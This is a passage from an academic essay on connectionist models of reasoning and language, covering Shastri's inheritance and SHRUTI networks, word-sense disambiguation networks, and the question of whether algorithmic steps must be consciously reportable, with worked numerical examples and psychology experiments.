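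Shastri warns that the results will be anomalous unless the classes above an individual that have counts for the property form a tree. Suppose Susan is a Quaker, and the network places Quakers under both "Christian" and "member of a peace church", each with its own counts of beliefs. The evidence from Quakers then reaches the binder for persons by two routes and is counted twice. With the counts above, the odds that Susan is a pacifist should be 40 to 10, or 4 to 1, but the network makes them 64 to 1.

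### Which activity is a step?

A compiler produces Shastri's network, and Rumelhart and McClelland would expect an exact high-level description only when a network is compiled. But this compiler translates a list of classes, properties and counts that contains no procedure. Given this list, the theory of evidence determines the odds for each answer, which belong to Marr's computational level. We still have to examine the network's activity to find the steps it takes.

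One natural procedure would check for a stored fact about Dick and, if there is none, find his classes, combine their counts for each belief, and choose the belief with more support. QUAKER's activity clearly belongs to this procedure, because it means that Quaker is one of Dick's classes. Holding QUAKER at zero would leave only the evidence from Republicans and change the answer to non-pacifist, by 8 to 1.

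QUAKER's activation is 1/50, or 0.02, because the link from DICK has a weight of one divided by the number of Quakers. The binders that QUAKER feeds need some input from it, but not a particular amount. So for this question, the fact that QUAKER is active is algorithmic, and its exact activation is implementational. In a recognition question, the network compares the activations of concept units to find the best match, so the amounts matter too.

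Two units of the same kind can differ in whether the procedure needs their states. Shastri calls both binders and relays "control nodes", which suggests that they only route activation. That description fits the binder for pacifist Quakers fairly well. Its activation is 1 whenever QUAKER, "has-belief" and INHERIT have just been active, and the counts are in the weights on its outgoing links. We could leave it out of the procedure and still predict everything that follows. The binder for pacifist persons, however, holds the combined evidence of 0.04, which any program that followed the procedure would need to produce in some form.

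The case for counting the relays as part of the procedure is weaker. An ordinary program that follows links one at a time doesn't need them, because it can go up instead of down. But they help carry out a policy that does belong to the procedure, which is to climb only if there is no stored fact about Dick. Without that policy, the network might give the wrong answer for a Republican whose pacifism is on record.

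"Has-belief" and INHERIT stay on throughout and represent the question. They don't change, so it would be odd to call them steps, but a self-contained description must include them because DICK's activity alone doesn't determine whether the network will next produce Dick's beliefs or his ethnic origin.

Shastri and Feldman's rule is commutative and associative, so the order in which evidence is combined doesn't affect the result. A serial program might multiply in the evidence from the Quakers first and then the Republicans, which would create a partial result that the network never has. If Dick belonged to a third class, the serial program would also take longer, but the network wouldn't. So the two fail Pylyshyn's test of complexity equivalence, though the four-part procedure describes both.

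One could also treat the entire inference as a single step. Shastri suggests that inheritance and recognition may be the smallest operations that complex symbolic reasoning can invoke and get results from. In Feldman and Shastri's example, a routine for choosing wine queries the taste of ham and acts on the answer, "salty". The routine has no access to the binder that produced this answer, so the binder is implementational relative to the routine.

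Timing gives some support to the view that inheritance is a basic operation. An inherited answer always takes $d+3$ time steps, where $d$ is the length of the longest path in the hierarchy, regardless of which classes are involved or how closely the evidence is balanced, whereas settling time varies with the input. But if inheritance is a basic operation, an account of how someone judges Dick would leave out the most interesting part, the weighing of Quakers against Republicans. Newell and Simon's complaint about operations that are too large applies here.

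Because of the fixed wait, all inherited answers are ready to use after the same delay, even though the network reaches QUAKER before PERSON and so passes through the levels of the hierarchy. Even if some process read each answer as soon as it arrived, an extra level would add only about one time step. Feldman and Shastri put the firing time of neurons at a few milliseconds, so the added delay would be far smaller than the 75 milliseconds per level that Collins and Quillian found. If people answered equally fast at every level, that therefore wouldn't show that they skip levels.

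Shastri calls this kind of inference reflexive. It takes at most a few hundred milliseconds and no effort, and the person isn't aware of the steps. Adding 391 and 427, by contrast, is reflective, because the person reasons slowly, deliberately and with awareness. Shastri evidently thinks a reasoner can go through steps without noticing them, though this is disputed.

### Roles that fire together

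Reflexive inference can be elaborate. In one version of *Little Red Riding Hood*, the wolf is about to attack when we read that he "heard some wood cutters nearby and so he decided to wait." We understand at once why he waits, but the explanation takes several steps. If the wolf approaches, the girl will scream, the woodcutters will hear her and come to help, and they may hurt the wolf. To follow this, a reasoner has to keep track of who screams, who hears and who gets hurt.

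Permanent binders can't do this, because a network would need one for every individual in every role it might ever fill. Activating all the roles and individuals at once also fails, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally showed. Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, use timing instead. Active units for individuals and roles fire in a repeating cycle of about 10 milliseconds, with each pulse lasting about 1 millisecond. A role unit that fires at the same moment as MARY has Mary as its filler. A 1993 article with the same main title calls the model SHRUTI.

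Suppose the network receives the fact that John gave Mary a book. JOHN fires together with the role "giver", MARY with "recipient", and BOOK with "object given", each pair at its own point in the cycle. Two rules are wired into the network, that whoever receives something owns it and that owners can sell what they own. The first rule consists of links from "recipient" to "owner" and from "object given" to "object owned". Similar links run from the roles in owning to the roles in selling. The inference then takes two cycles:

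| | Fires with JOHN | Fires with MARY | Fires with BOOK |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | giver | recipient | object given |
| After one cycle | giver | recipient, owner | object given, object owned |
| After two cycles | giver | recipient, owner, possible seller | object given, object owned, object for sale |

The network takes about 20 milliseconds to represent that Mary can sell the book. This time depends on the length of the chain of inferences, not on how many other rules the network contains, because the network applies all applicable rules in parallel.

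Shastri and Ajjanagadde say that SHRUTI has no explicit mechanism for inference and doesn't rewrite symbols according to logical rules. But it can follow a rule without containing a statement of it, as Touretzky's thermostat can. Each row of the table adds the conclusions of one more rule. A symbolic program that kept a list of roles and fillers could go through the same three states. SHRUTI and the program are strongly equivalent at this level of description, provided the program also applies all its rules in parallel.

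This description leaves out the exact moment at which MARY fires. Shastri and Ajjanagadde note that the phase is not critical, as long as each role fires with its filler and different individuals fire at different times. If we divide the cycle into ten slots, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to assign three individuals to them, all representing the same facts. "Owner" firing with MARY is therefore an algorithmic state, while "owner" firing in the third millisecond is an implementational one. The firing of individual cells is also implementational, since the model still works if a group of units replaces each one to protect against noise.

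SHRUTI stores permanent facts differently. For the fact that John gave Mary the book, a special unit receives a steady signal whenever the network processes an act of giving. The role "recipient" interrupts this signal each time it fires, unless MARY fires at the same moment and cancels the interruption. The other roles work in the same way. If nothing interrupts the signal for a full cycle, the unit becomes active. It therefore responds when the question is whether John gave Mary something, but not whether he gave Susan something. The unit's activity is the step of finding that a stored fact answers the question, while the interruptions and cancellations implement the matching.

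Until such a unit becomes active, the fact is only a pattern of connections and plays no part in the reasoning. In *A Connectionist Treatment of Negation and Inconsistency*, Shastri and Grannes use this difference to explain how someone can hold two inconsistent beliefs without realising it. Their model detects the contradiction only if both beliefs become active during the same episode of reasoning and few enough inferences separate them.

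### Where the timing runs out

With a cycle of 10 milliseconds and pulses of 1 millisecond, at most ten individuals can fire at separate times. Shastri and Ajjanagadde put the practical limit at about seven, because real timing drifts. Bindings have no such limit, since any number of roles can fire in time with MARY. In its basic form, the network can hold only one temporary fact for each relation, so it can't represent John giving Mary a book and Mary giving Tom a car at the same time. Shastri and Ajjanagadde outline an extension that would allow several facts per relation. The rules also have to form a graph without loops, which excludes circular causes.

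Long chains of inference are a problem too, because each link may shift the timing slightly. Shastri and Ajjanagadde consider shifts of up to 5% of a pulse per link. Seven pulses fill 7 of the 10 milliseconds, which leaves a gap of about 0.4 milliseconds between neighbours. Each pulse can drift by about 0.2 milliseconds before they start to overlap, so in the worst case the limit is four links. With five individuals instead of seven, the gaps are wider and the limit rises to ten.

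SHRUTI implements the algorithm that keeps a list of roles and fillers only within these limits, and otherwise approximates it. If an eighth individual's pulses overlap with Mary's, "owner" may fire with both, and we can't predict what follows without the exact times of the pulses. A program that stored a written list could add an eighth name without this problem. The 1993 article treats the limit as a prediction about people, linking the capacity of the working memory used in reflexive reasoning to how slowly neurons can oscillate in step and how precisely they can synchronise. If that is right, these limits on timing determine which inferences people can make, even though timing is implementational in any single inference.

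Critics have questioned whether firing together is enough to represent a binding. Love objects that it has no direction, so it doesn't distinguish a role from its filler. This does little harm in the example of the book, because "owner" and MARY are different units and we know which is the role. It matters more when one fact fills a role in another, as in "Tom believes that Mary owns the book", and Love doubts that synchrony can handle such complex structures. Park, Robertson and Stenning, in *Reasoning with Limited Unification in a Connectionist Rule-Based System*, also argue that the 1993 mechanism is fundamentally limited as a way of binding variables. If so, the algorithm that SHRUTI implements is narrower than general reasoning with rules, even for a handful of individuals and a short chain.

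## Networks that choose between word senses

In networks that choose between the senses of a word, the senses compete until the network settles, and one of them may lead for a while and then lose. These networks have no schedule like that of Shastri's inheritance network, which finishes after a number of steps that depends only on the depth of the hierarchy.

Small and colleagues cite an informal count by Gentner in which the 20 most frequent nouns averaged 7.3 senses each and the 20 most frequent verbs averaged 12.4. Small had listed 57 senses for "take" alone. People choose among word senses every day with little effort, using grammar, the neighbouring words and what they know about the world.

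### Words, senses and roles

Small and colleagues arrange their units in three levels. Units at the lexical level stand for words and turn on one after another as the words arrive. They excite units for the words' senses at the next level, so "cart" excites both WAGON, the noun, and TRANSPORT, the verb. Units at the third level stand for roles specific to each verb, such as the thing thrown and the thing vomited.

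Excitatory links run in both directions, so a filled role can support the sense it belongs to. Inhibitory links connect alternatives that can't both be true, such as SOMEMAN and SOMEWOMAN. Small and colleagues use the term "coalition" for a group of units that support one another, and a coalition is stable if the excitation exceeds the inhibition. After "a man threw", the stable coalition includes the units for "man" and "threw", SOMEMAN, PROPEL and the role of thrower. A reading of the sentence therefore corresponds to a whole coalition, and PROPEL is only its most informative member.

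Their trace of "A man threw up a ball" describes a design, not a run of a program. It leaves out some of the necessary connections, and the reader has to assume that the network forms the right coalitions. The sequence PROPEL, VOMIT, PROPEL is therefore what the designers wanted the network to do. Cottrell and Small's 1983 model has the same three levels.

Waltz and Pollack's 1985 model has four parts, according to Selman: input, syntax, word senses and context. A conventional parser first works out every grammatical structure the sentence could have, and the program then builds a new network for that sentence. The model represents context by linking each concept to a set of microfeatures, which have names, unlike the learned microfeatures in Hendler's experiment. WEEKEND, for example, is linked to DAY and WEEK but also to RESTAURANT and BAR. Activating one concept raises the activation of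 others that share its microfeatures, and the pattern of activity at any moment represents the current context.

In this model, an ordinary symbolic parser finds the candidate structures and the network selects among them. The parser's steps are algorithmic on almost any account, so the states that are hard to classify all arise while the network settles.

### The astronomer and the star

Touretzky describes how Pollack's model interprets "The astronomer married the star". The ASTRONOMER unit gives HEAVENLY-BODY a higher initial activation than MOVIE-STAR, but the constraints from MARRIED favour a person, and HEAVENLY-BODY eventually loses. Waltz and Pollack's 1984 paper had already included garden-path sentences, which first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation, that depend on meaning.

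An invented network with only two units shows how such a reversal can happen. Both units use this rule:

$$\text{new activation} = 0.8 \times \text{own activation} + \text{input} - 0.3 \times \text{rival's activation}$$

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the unit takes the value 0 or 1 instead. The heavenly-body unit starts at 0.60, because "astronomer" has already activated it, and the film-star unit starts at 0.20. From then on, the rest of the sentence supplies a constant input of 0.1 to the heavenly-body unit and 0.3 to the film-star unit. After one update, the heavenly-body unit is at 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.52, and the film-star unit is at 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.28. Both units update at the same time, with these results:

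| Update | Heavenly body | Film star | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.20 | Heavenly body |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.28 | Heavenly body |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.37 | Heavenly body |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.46 | Film star |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.57 | Film star |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.69 | Film star |
| 6 | 0 | 0.82 | Film star |

Two more updates take the film-star unit to 1, and the network has settled.

### Which rows are steps?

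We could count only the settled state as algorithmic, or the order in which the senses lead, or every pair of activations in the table.

The case for counting only the settled state is stronger than it looks. Let $L$ be the heavenly-body unit's lead, meaning its activation minus the film-star unit's. Subtracting one update rule from the other gives

$$L_{\text{new}} = 1.1L - 0.2$$

The lead can't be more than 1, so each update reduces it by at least 0.1. Even if the heavenly-body unit starts at 1 and the film-star unit at 0, the film-star unit is ahead by the eighth update. With these inputs, film star wins from any starting point. If we start the heavenly-body unit at 0, the network gives the same answer a little sooner. The early lead of the wrong sense affects only how long the network takes, so an explanation of how it chooses its answer could reasonably leave that lead out.

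But this conclusion depends on the inputs. If both units receive 0.2, the constant in the formula disappears and the lead grows by 10% at each update. Starting from 0.60 and 0.20, the heavenly-body unit now stays ahead and wins, but it would lose if we swapped the starting values. So even with the same units and update rule, whether an early lead affects the answer can depend on the sentence.

It also matters whether anything uses the activations before the network settles. *Jumping to Conclusions* (Hirst, 1984) states that most listeners take "star" in the astronomer sentence to mean a heavenly body. If the two-unit network represents such a listener, some other process must act on the leading sense too early. A process that checked after two updates would get "heavenly body", and one that checked after three would get "film star". The early lead would then be a step in how the listener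 reaches the mistaken interpretation.

Alternatively, the wrong sense may win outright in the listener, who then has to start again. Pollack (1982), in *Natural Language Processing Using Spreading Activation and Lateral Inhibition*, suggests that garden paths result from "irreversible inhibition of expectations". This fits the version with equal inputs better than the version in the table, where the network recovers without help. The two accounts make different predictions about recovery. A listener who has to start again needs a further process to detect the nonsense and restart the competition, whereas a network that recovers by itself needs only time.

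The current leader and the inputs are not always enough to predict the next leader, although the list of leaders, "heavenly body, then film star", is easy to read as a sequence of hypotheses. At the start, heavenly body leads, and it still leads after the next update. It also leads after the second update, but film star leads after the third, even though the inputs have not changed. Adding the rule "change after three updates" would fix the prediction only for this starting point. When the two senses receive equal inputs, the leader never changes, so the current leader is enough to predict the next one.

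Counting every activation avoids the problem, since the update rule determines each row from the one before. But it includes more detail than we need. Suppose the units start at 0.80 and 0.40 instead of 0.60 and 0.20. The lead is still 0.4, and it again falls to 0.24, then 0.06, before film star overtakes. The formula for $L$ predicts this without using either unit's activation. It is exact until a unit reaches 0 or 1, which happens in the last row of the table, where the formula gives film star a lead of 0.83 instead of 0.82.

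The size of the lead is the best description of the competition in this little network, though none of the three proposals mentions it. It's simpler than the full list of activations and can predict both the change of leader and when it happens. It also helps explain a contrast that Hirst points out. People usually have no trouble with "The lawyer bent the bar", although "lawyer" should favour the legal profession just as "astronomer" favours the heavenly body. Hirst puts the two sentences on opposite sides of a threshold. A list of leaders could record that only one of the sentences misleads people, but an explanation would need the strength of the associations.

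### Half of each reading

The size of the lead works so well here because the update rule is simple. Pollack's rule is different. Each unit adds up the activations of its neighbours, multiplied by the weights of the links, to get a contribution $C$, which the program scales to lie between −1 and 1. If $V$ is the unit's activation, $M$ its maximum and $m$ its minimum, the next activation is

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \max(C,0)(M-V) + \min(C,0)(V-m)$$

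A positive contribution moves the unit part of the way to its maximum, and a negative one part of the way to its minimum. With a maximum of 1, a contribution of 0.5 raises a unit from 0.2 to 0.6, but another from 0.8 to only 0.9. The size of one sense's lead over another therefore no longer determines by itself what happens next. Suppose one sense leads by 0.4, and only the trailing sense receives a contribution of 0.5. The trailing sense draws level if the activations were 0.6 and 0.2, but if they were 1 and 0.6, it reaches 0.8 and is still behind.

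Pollack ran this rule on a hand-built network for "John ate up the street". The word "up" might be a preposition, meaning John ate somewhere up the street, or it might go with "ate", meaning John consumed the street. The network has competing units for the two structures of the whole sentence, and others for the two verb phrases, "ate up the street" and "ate up".

At first, the sentence unit for the preposition reading was more active than its rival, but so was the verb-phrase unit for "ate up", which belongs to the other reading. Pollack calls this selection inconsistent. The network took about 30 updates to reach a consistent interpretation, with "up" as a preposition.

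Before that, no grammatical analysis of the sentence contained both of the leading units. We can still list a leader for each competition, but we can't call the whole state a hypothesis about the sentence, though we could when VOMIT led. Each unit might still stand for a hypothesis about its own part of the sentence. A symbolic parser that always kept its partial structures consistent would never go through this state, even if it ended with the same analysis.

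Pollack then changed the network in two separate ways. Strengthening the link from "up" to "particle", the category it belongs to in "ate up", made the preposition reading lose much more quickly. Adding units for the place and the object of eating, with links reflecting that people are likely to eat on a street but unlikely to eat the street itself, favored the preposition reading instead, and after 15 updates all the units for the "ate up" reading were falling rapidly. Both changes are easy to describe as facts about language or the world, so they belong in an account of how the network chooses. The inconsistent state is harder to defend as a step, because it seems to arise from letting the two competitions run partly independently. But if another process had read the verb phrase early, it would have received "ate up", and the inconsistency would have had consequences.

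### What settling leaves behind

Even a settled state can contain more than the winning sense. *Connectionist Parsing* (Cottrell, 1985) describes a network for "deck" with a unit for each of four definitions: part of a ship, a pack of cards, to decorate and to strike. Each definition excites a unit for its meaning and a unit for its part of speech, noun or verb. The definitions inhibit one another, but too weakly for any to win without support from the rest of the sentence.

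Suppose the sentence supports the ship meaning. The ship meaning unit suppresses the other meaning units and strengthens the ship definition, which helps the noun unit outcompete the verb unit. The ship definition inhibits the card definition, but the noun unit supports it. With suitable weights, the card definition weakens but stays active while its meaning unit is off, so the rest of the network receives no sign that the card definition is still active.

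Cottrell predicts from this that if a later word shows the choice was wrong, people should recover more easily when the correct sense is the same part of speech as the chosen one, because its definition is still active. A description that records only the result, "ship", would miss this difference. The leftover activity of the card definition is implementational as long as the choice is right, but any account of how the network corrects itself has to include it.

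The order in which activation arrives can also affect the final answer. Lyn Frazier proposed that people attach each new phrase to a sentence using the fewest new nodes the grammar allows. Cottrell's explanation is that activation takes longer to reach a structure with more nodes, so the simpler structure becomes active first and can begin suppressing its competitor.

"Use the fewest nodes" can be treated as a step in an algorithm, and the race between structures as its implementation, if the structure with the head start always wins. But Cottrell's semantic network can support the slower structure during the race. Whether it does so in time depends on how far each structure has got, which can't be predicted by counting nodes. The rule is therefore only an approximation of the network, and the exact procedure includes the race.

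### Evidence from listeners

The idea of activating all of a word's senses and then selecting one came from experiments on people. In 1979 David Swinney had people listen to passages, including one about a man who finds spiders, roaches and other "bugs" in his room. When they heard "bugs", a string of letters appeared on a screen and they had to decide whether it was a word. They responded faster to both ANT and SPY than to an unrelated word, SEW, although the passage was clearly about insects. When the letters appeared three syllables later, they responded faster only to ANT.

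Seidenberg, Tanenhaus and two colleagues published similar findings in 1982. As Cottrell summarises them, the pattern described earlier for "tire", which can be a noun or a verb, also holds for words with two noun meanings, except when the word follows another that is strongly related to one of its meanings, as with "straw".

"The astronomer married the star" seems to be such an exception too. Both meanings of "star" are nouns, and "astronomer" is strongly related to one of them. The experiments therefore suggest that the film-star meaning may not be active at all at first, whereas in Pollack's network it is active but less so than the other meaning. This difference doesn't necessarily refute the model. If the film-star unit in the two-unit network starts at 0 instead of 0.20, it overtakes the other unit after four updates instead of three. An experiment could also fail to detect a meaning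 that was only slightly active.

Listeners can keep both meanings for longer when they need to. Cottrell cites an experiment by Hudson and Tanenhaus (1984) with sentences like "The teacher looked at her pupils and noticed that they were dilated". Both meanings of "pupils" stayed active for up to 500 milliseconds, since the first clause doesn't show which one is intended. Hirst argues from examples that people sometimes wait for the end of a clause. In "Nadia's favorite book is her signed first edition of *The House at Pooh Corner*", they can't tell until the final phrase that "book" means a printed volume rather than a literary work.

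These findings count against treating only the final choice as a step in human comprehension. Keeping both meanings of "pupils" available has a purpose, because the second clause may require either one. A listener who had already dropped the eye meaning would have to search again on hearing "dilated". Knowing that both meanings are available and that the listener hears "dilated" is enough to predict that the listener will choose eyes. If the word were "noisy" instead, we would predict schoolchildren.

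But the experiments give much less support to the claim that different meanings are most active at different times. They compare related words with unrelated ones, so they indicate which meanings are active but not which is most active. Even if ANT is primed more than SPY, the reason could be that "ant" is more closely related to one meaning of "bugs" than "spy" is to the other.

The experiments also don't establish that people go through a series of competing activations. A meaning that is active at the end of a word and inactive 200 milliseconds later may have faded gradually or been removed all at once. Hirst drew on the same experiments for Polaroid Words, which eliminate senses outright. Deciding between elimination and a network would require measurements at many points within those 200 milliseconds, preferably with sentences that vary how close the competition is. If people use a network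 like the one in the table, a smaller early lead should disappear sooner. There is no reason to expect this from a process that checks each sense against a rule.

Cottrell's card definition stays active after its meaning unit has turned off, so a test that depends on related meanings wouldn't detect it. Its effect would appear only when the listener had to change to another sense. The lack of a speed-up after 200 milliseconds in these experiments therefore doesn't prove that nothing is left of the rejected meaning.

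### Hirst's objections, and Cottrell's

Cottrell developed the approach in a 1985 dissertation, which became a book in 1989. Hirst, reviewing the book in *A Connectionist Approach to Word Sense Disambiguation*, calls the system "pretty dinky" and says that it does nothing new. The system matters for its method, which uses local networks for everything, including grammar. If that is right, its value as psychology depends heavily on its intermediate states. A conventional program could produce the same interpretations, so the network adds something only if its way of reaching them is a better account of how people do so.

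One objection is that Cottrell has to rebuild in networks what computational linguists had spent 20 years working out. Hirst finds it a little perverse to labour over a parser for "Bob barfed badly" when much better parsers exist. Connectionists could reply that their systems will one day be faster and more elegant, with the principles of grammar emerging from the network. Hirst regards this as "an article of faith rather than science", but also grants that symbolic systems have great difficulty balancing conflicting preferences and that networks do this well.

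Selman also notes that the networks that choose word senses can each handle only a few sentences, and that their designers had no systematic method for setting the weights. This weakens the evidence from any particular trace, because when someone adjusts the weights until the network interprets a sentence correctly, the order in which the senses lead may reflect those adjustments more than a general method of reading.

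Hirst also criticises the separate role units for each verb. It seems wasteful to have one unit for the agent of throwing and another for the agent of vomiting, with no unit for agents in general, but Hirst knows of no psychological evidence that people activate a single concept of agent in every sentence that has one. We could group these units and describe the network as "finding the agent", but that state would exist only in our description. Changing the links of the throwing unit would not change the vomiting unit, so there would be no common step we could alter for all verbs.

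Cottrell's parser is easier to interpret, because a Lisp program generates it from a list of words and grammar rules. Hirst says it has no special claim to psychological reality. There is better psychological evidence for how its parts fit together. Cutting the connections between the grammar network and the role network makes the system have trouble understanding sentences in much the same way as some people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Cottrell cites patients who can judge whether fairly complex sentences are grammatical but can't use the grammar to work out who did what. This supports the idea of two separate processes that constrain each other, but doesn't particularly support the sequence of activations within either one.

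In *Toward Connectionist Semantics*, Cottrell, who designed the sense units, considers it a major weakness of the earlier model that each meaning was a single unit with an awkward label. A unit's meaning depends on its connections, and a fixed list of senses is too coarse. For example, we imagine a small toy if Billy picks up a truck, but a real truck if Superman does. If Tommy lugs a truck up a hill, we imagine a toy heavier than Billy's, or perhaps the same toy and a smaller child.

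Cottrell proposes replacing each sense with a set of connected microfeatures, such as size and weight, that adjust to the rest of the sentence. Such a network could settle on a suitable truck without ever choosing between listed senses. We could still group its states into "toy truck" and "real truck" and record which was more strongly supported, but this would leave out the difference between Billy's truck and Tommy's. Language models raise the same difficulty, since nobody gives them a list of senses to choose from.

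## Whether algorithmic states must be reportable

A listener who hears "John began to tire" is usually unaware that the wheels meaning was ever active, and nobody experiences a word sense as standing at 0.43. One might conclude that such activations can't be steps in reasoning. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The steps of a piece of reasoning are states that the reasoner goes through.
2. A reasoner can report these states in words, while reasoning or just afterwards.
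3. No report that a reasoner could give would match the activations of a network as it settles.
4. Those activations are therefore not steps, and belong to the implementation.

The argument depends on what "reasoner" means. If it means whatever carries out the algorithm, premise 2 is false, because Marr's cash register carries digits and can't report anything. If it means the person as a conscious speaker, premise 2 is more plausible, but premise 1 then assumes that nothing outside the person's awareness can be a step, which is the point in dispute.

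Premise 3 depends on how detailed the report has to be. Nobody would say "VOMIT is at 0.8", but a listener might well say "I thought for a moment that he'd been sick", which matches VOMIT's brief lead. The argument would then exclude the exact numbers but not the sequence PROPEL, VOMIT, PROPEL.

The criterion also needs to limit what counts as being able to report a state. An engineer could connect every unit to a loudspeaker that announces its activation, and every state would then be reportable. The criterion is only interesting if it concerns the reasoner's ordinary means of reporting, so we need to know how those work.

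### What short-term memory makes available

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can reliably report only what they have attended to. This information enters short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items, and people can put it into words while it is there. Some of it also reaches long-term memory, where it is harder to find and easy to confuse with similar information.

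Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head might at various moments hold in mind the 7, the carried 3, the first product (315), the 1 and the answer (765), and can report all of these. Someone who adds 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, and can't say how they found it. Recognising something familiar may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves no intermediate results in short-term memory. Searching for a half-forgotten name can take many seconds, and people can often report the cues they tried.

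This helps explain why listeners might notice the misreading of "threw up" but not the much briefer wheel meaning of "tire". It doesn't settle whether the two meanings play the same role in interpreting the sentence.

Practice is a problem for the criterion. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled program, which the computer no longer has to interpret instruction by instruction. The skill typically becomes about ten times faster, and its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory. On this account, the person still goes through the intermediate steps. If steps had to be reportable, the carried 3 would stop being a step once the person got good at multiplication, even if they still worked it out and used it.

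Practice can also remove a step altogether, as when someone memorises that 17 times 45 is 765. Either way, the person has nothing to report, but the two cases may produce different mistakes. Someone who still carries will occasionally forget the 3 and answer 735, while someone who has memorised the product has no particular reason to make that mistake.

Ericsson and Simon treat a report as data, like a reaction time, that a theory of the person's thinking has to explain, rather than as a direct view of the process. If an experimenter asks, "Did you use X as a subgoal?", the answer "yes" is weak evidence, because the person could give it without remembering anything. The evidence is stronger if the person says without prompting, "I was first trying to get X", and if X is relevant to the problem and fits what else we know about the solution. Asking people how they generally solved a long series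 of problems is less useful, because it encourages them to theorise.

Thinking aloud can also alter how accurately people do simple additions or choose between gambles, although Ericsson and Simon expected it only to slow people slightly, without changing the course of their thinking. When people report their thinking afterwards, they can forget and invent a good deal.

### Reasons people made up

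Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected cases in which people sincerely gave the wrong explanation. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

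Most then said something like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint. Some people had also seen a useless hint beforehand, in which Maier twirled a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had.

In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

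In another study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people judge what would plausibly have caused their response, rather than observing the process that produced it. Their report is correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. So even an accurate report may not come from access to the process it describes.

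Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that cues about what the experimenters expected could have influenced their subjects. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. So we can't use these results to estimate how often everyday reports are mistaken.

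*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection, that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report comparing the stockings and finding the last pair the best, without knowing why it seemed better. In the "threw up" network, this would be like reporting that PROPEL had overtaken VOMIT without knowing the weights.

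The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't show that all the reports were accurate. Maier's subjects said that the twirling weight had led them to the solution, an apparently false claim about how one thought led to another. Ericsson and Simon accept that such mistakes happen. They attribute them to experimenters asking for information the subjects had never attended to, so that the subjects had to infer an answer. Both sides therefore allow that someone can sincerely report a step that never took place, so a matching report isn't sufficient to make a state algorithmic.

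### Steps that leave nothing to report

Nisbett and Wilson think it would be absurd to ask people how far they relied on converging parallel lines when they judged depth. People have almost no awareness of how they see. Yet to explain how the visual system recovers depth from a flat image, we have to specify which cues it uses and how it combines them, which is what Marr wanted from the algorithmic level. If every algorithmic state had to be reportable, early vision would have an input, an output and hardware, but no algorithm.

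Parsing raises the same problem. People can say what a sentence means, but they usually can't say which grammatical structures they considered while interpreting it. An explanation of why some sentences mislead them has to mention those structures.

The problem also arises outside perception and grammar. Touretzky gives the example of John going into a restaurant where Mary works. We know at once that Mary will bring the menu and John will read it. Touretzky argues that this inference requires assigning John and Mary to variables for the customer and the waitress, but that it is not conscious problem solving. It resembles the inferences that Shastri calls reflexive. Touretzky also notes that Allen Newell used if-then rules to speculate about how a mind might run Harpy, a speech-understanding system, so even processing that follows rules needn't be conscious.

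A defender of the criterion could reply that none of this is reasoning, and reserve "step in reasoning" for states that a person can report. That usage is consistent, but the argument would then show only that unreportable activations are not conscious steps, which nobody disputes. These activations could still be steps of an algorithm for parsing, seeing or understanding a story.

### Conscious rules and intuition

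Smolensky offers a more principled reason for treating reportable states differently. He distinguishes a conscious rule interpreter, which follows verbal instructions one at a time, from an intuitive processor, which handles skilled performance. A physics student who works through a textbook method uses the rule interpreter, while an expert who sees the answer at once uses intuition. Verbal rules are useful to a culture because many people can learn them, check one another's results and apply them with little experience.

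The same network can follow stored rules and, after practice, answer directly. It stores a rule such as "if this condition holds, do that" as a pattern of activity. When the condition holds, part of the pattern is already present, and the connections restore the rest. The pattern then has to stay active while the network carries out the instruction. Each use of the rule also trains direct connections from the problem to the answer. With enough practice, the network produces the answer before it can retrieve even the first rule.

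Smolensky suggests that people are conscious only of patterns that extend over large regions of the network and stay stable for a relatively long time, though not necessarily of all such patterns. Experts would then stop noticing their steps because the direct route never forms such a pattern. Ericsson and Simon hold that a practised person still goes through the old steps without being aware of them, whereas Smolensky holds that the direct route replaces them. On either theory, the expert has nothing to report, so asking experts what they are thinking won't tell us which is right.

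Smolensky's distinction gives the criterion limited support. In conscious rule following, the reportable states form a sequence of steps, at least approximately. In intuition, however, Smolensky places the exact procedure at the level of the units, whose activity nobody can report. The criterion would count that procedure as implementation, even though there is no exact algorithm for it to implement.

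In *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues (1986) imagine that a network settles in a few tenths of a second and then stays in much the same state for about half a second. They suppose, for concreteness, that the contents of consciousness correspond to the average activity of a large group of units over a few hundred milliseconds. People would then be aware mainly of settled states, one interpretation after another. If the network settled unusually slowly, the average would include several changing patterns and the experience would be unclear.

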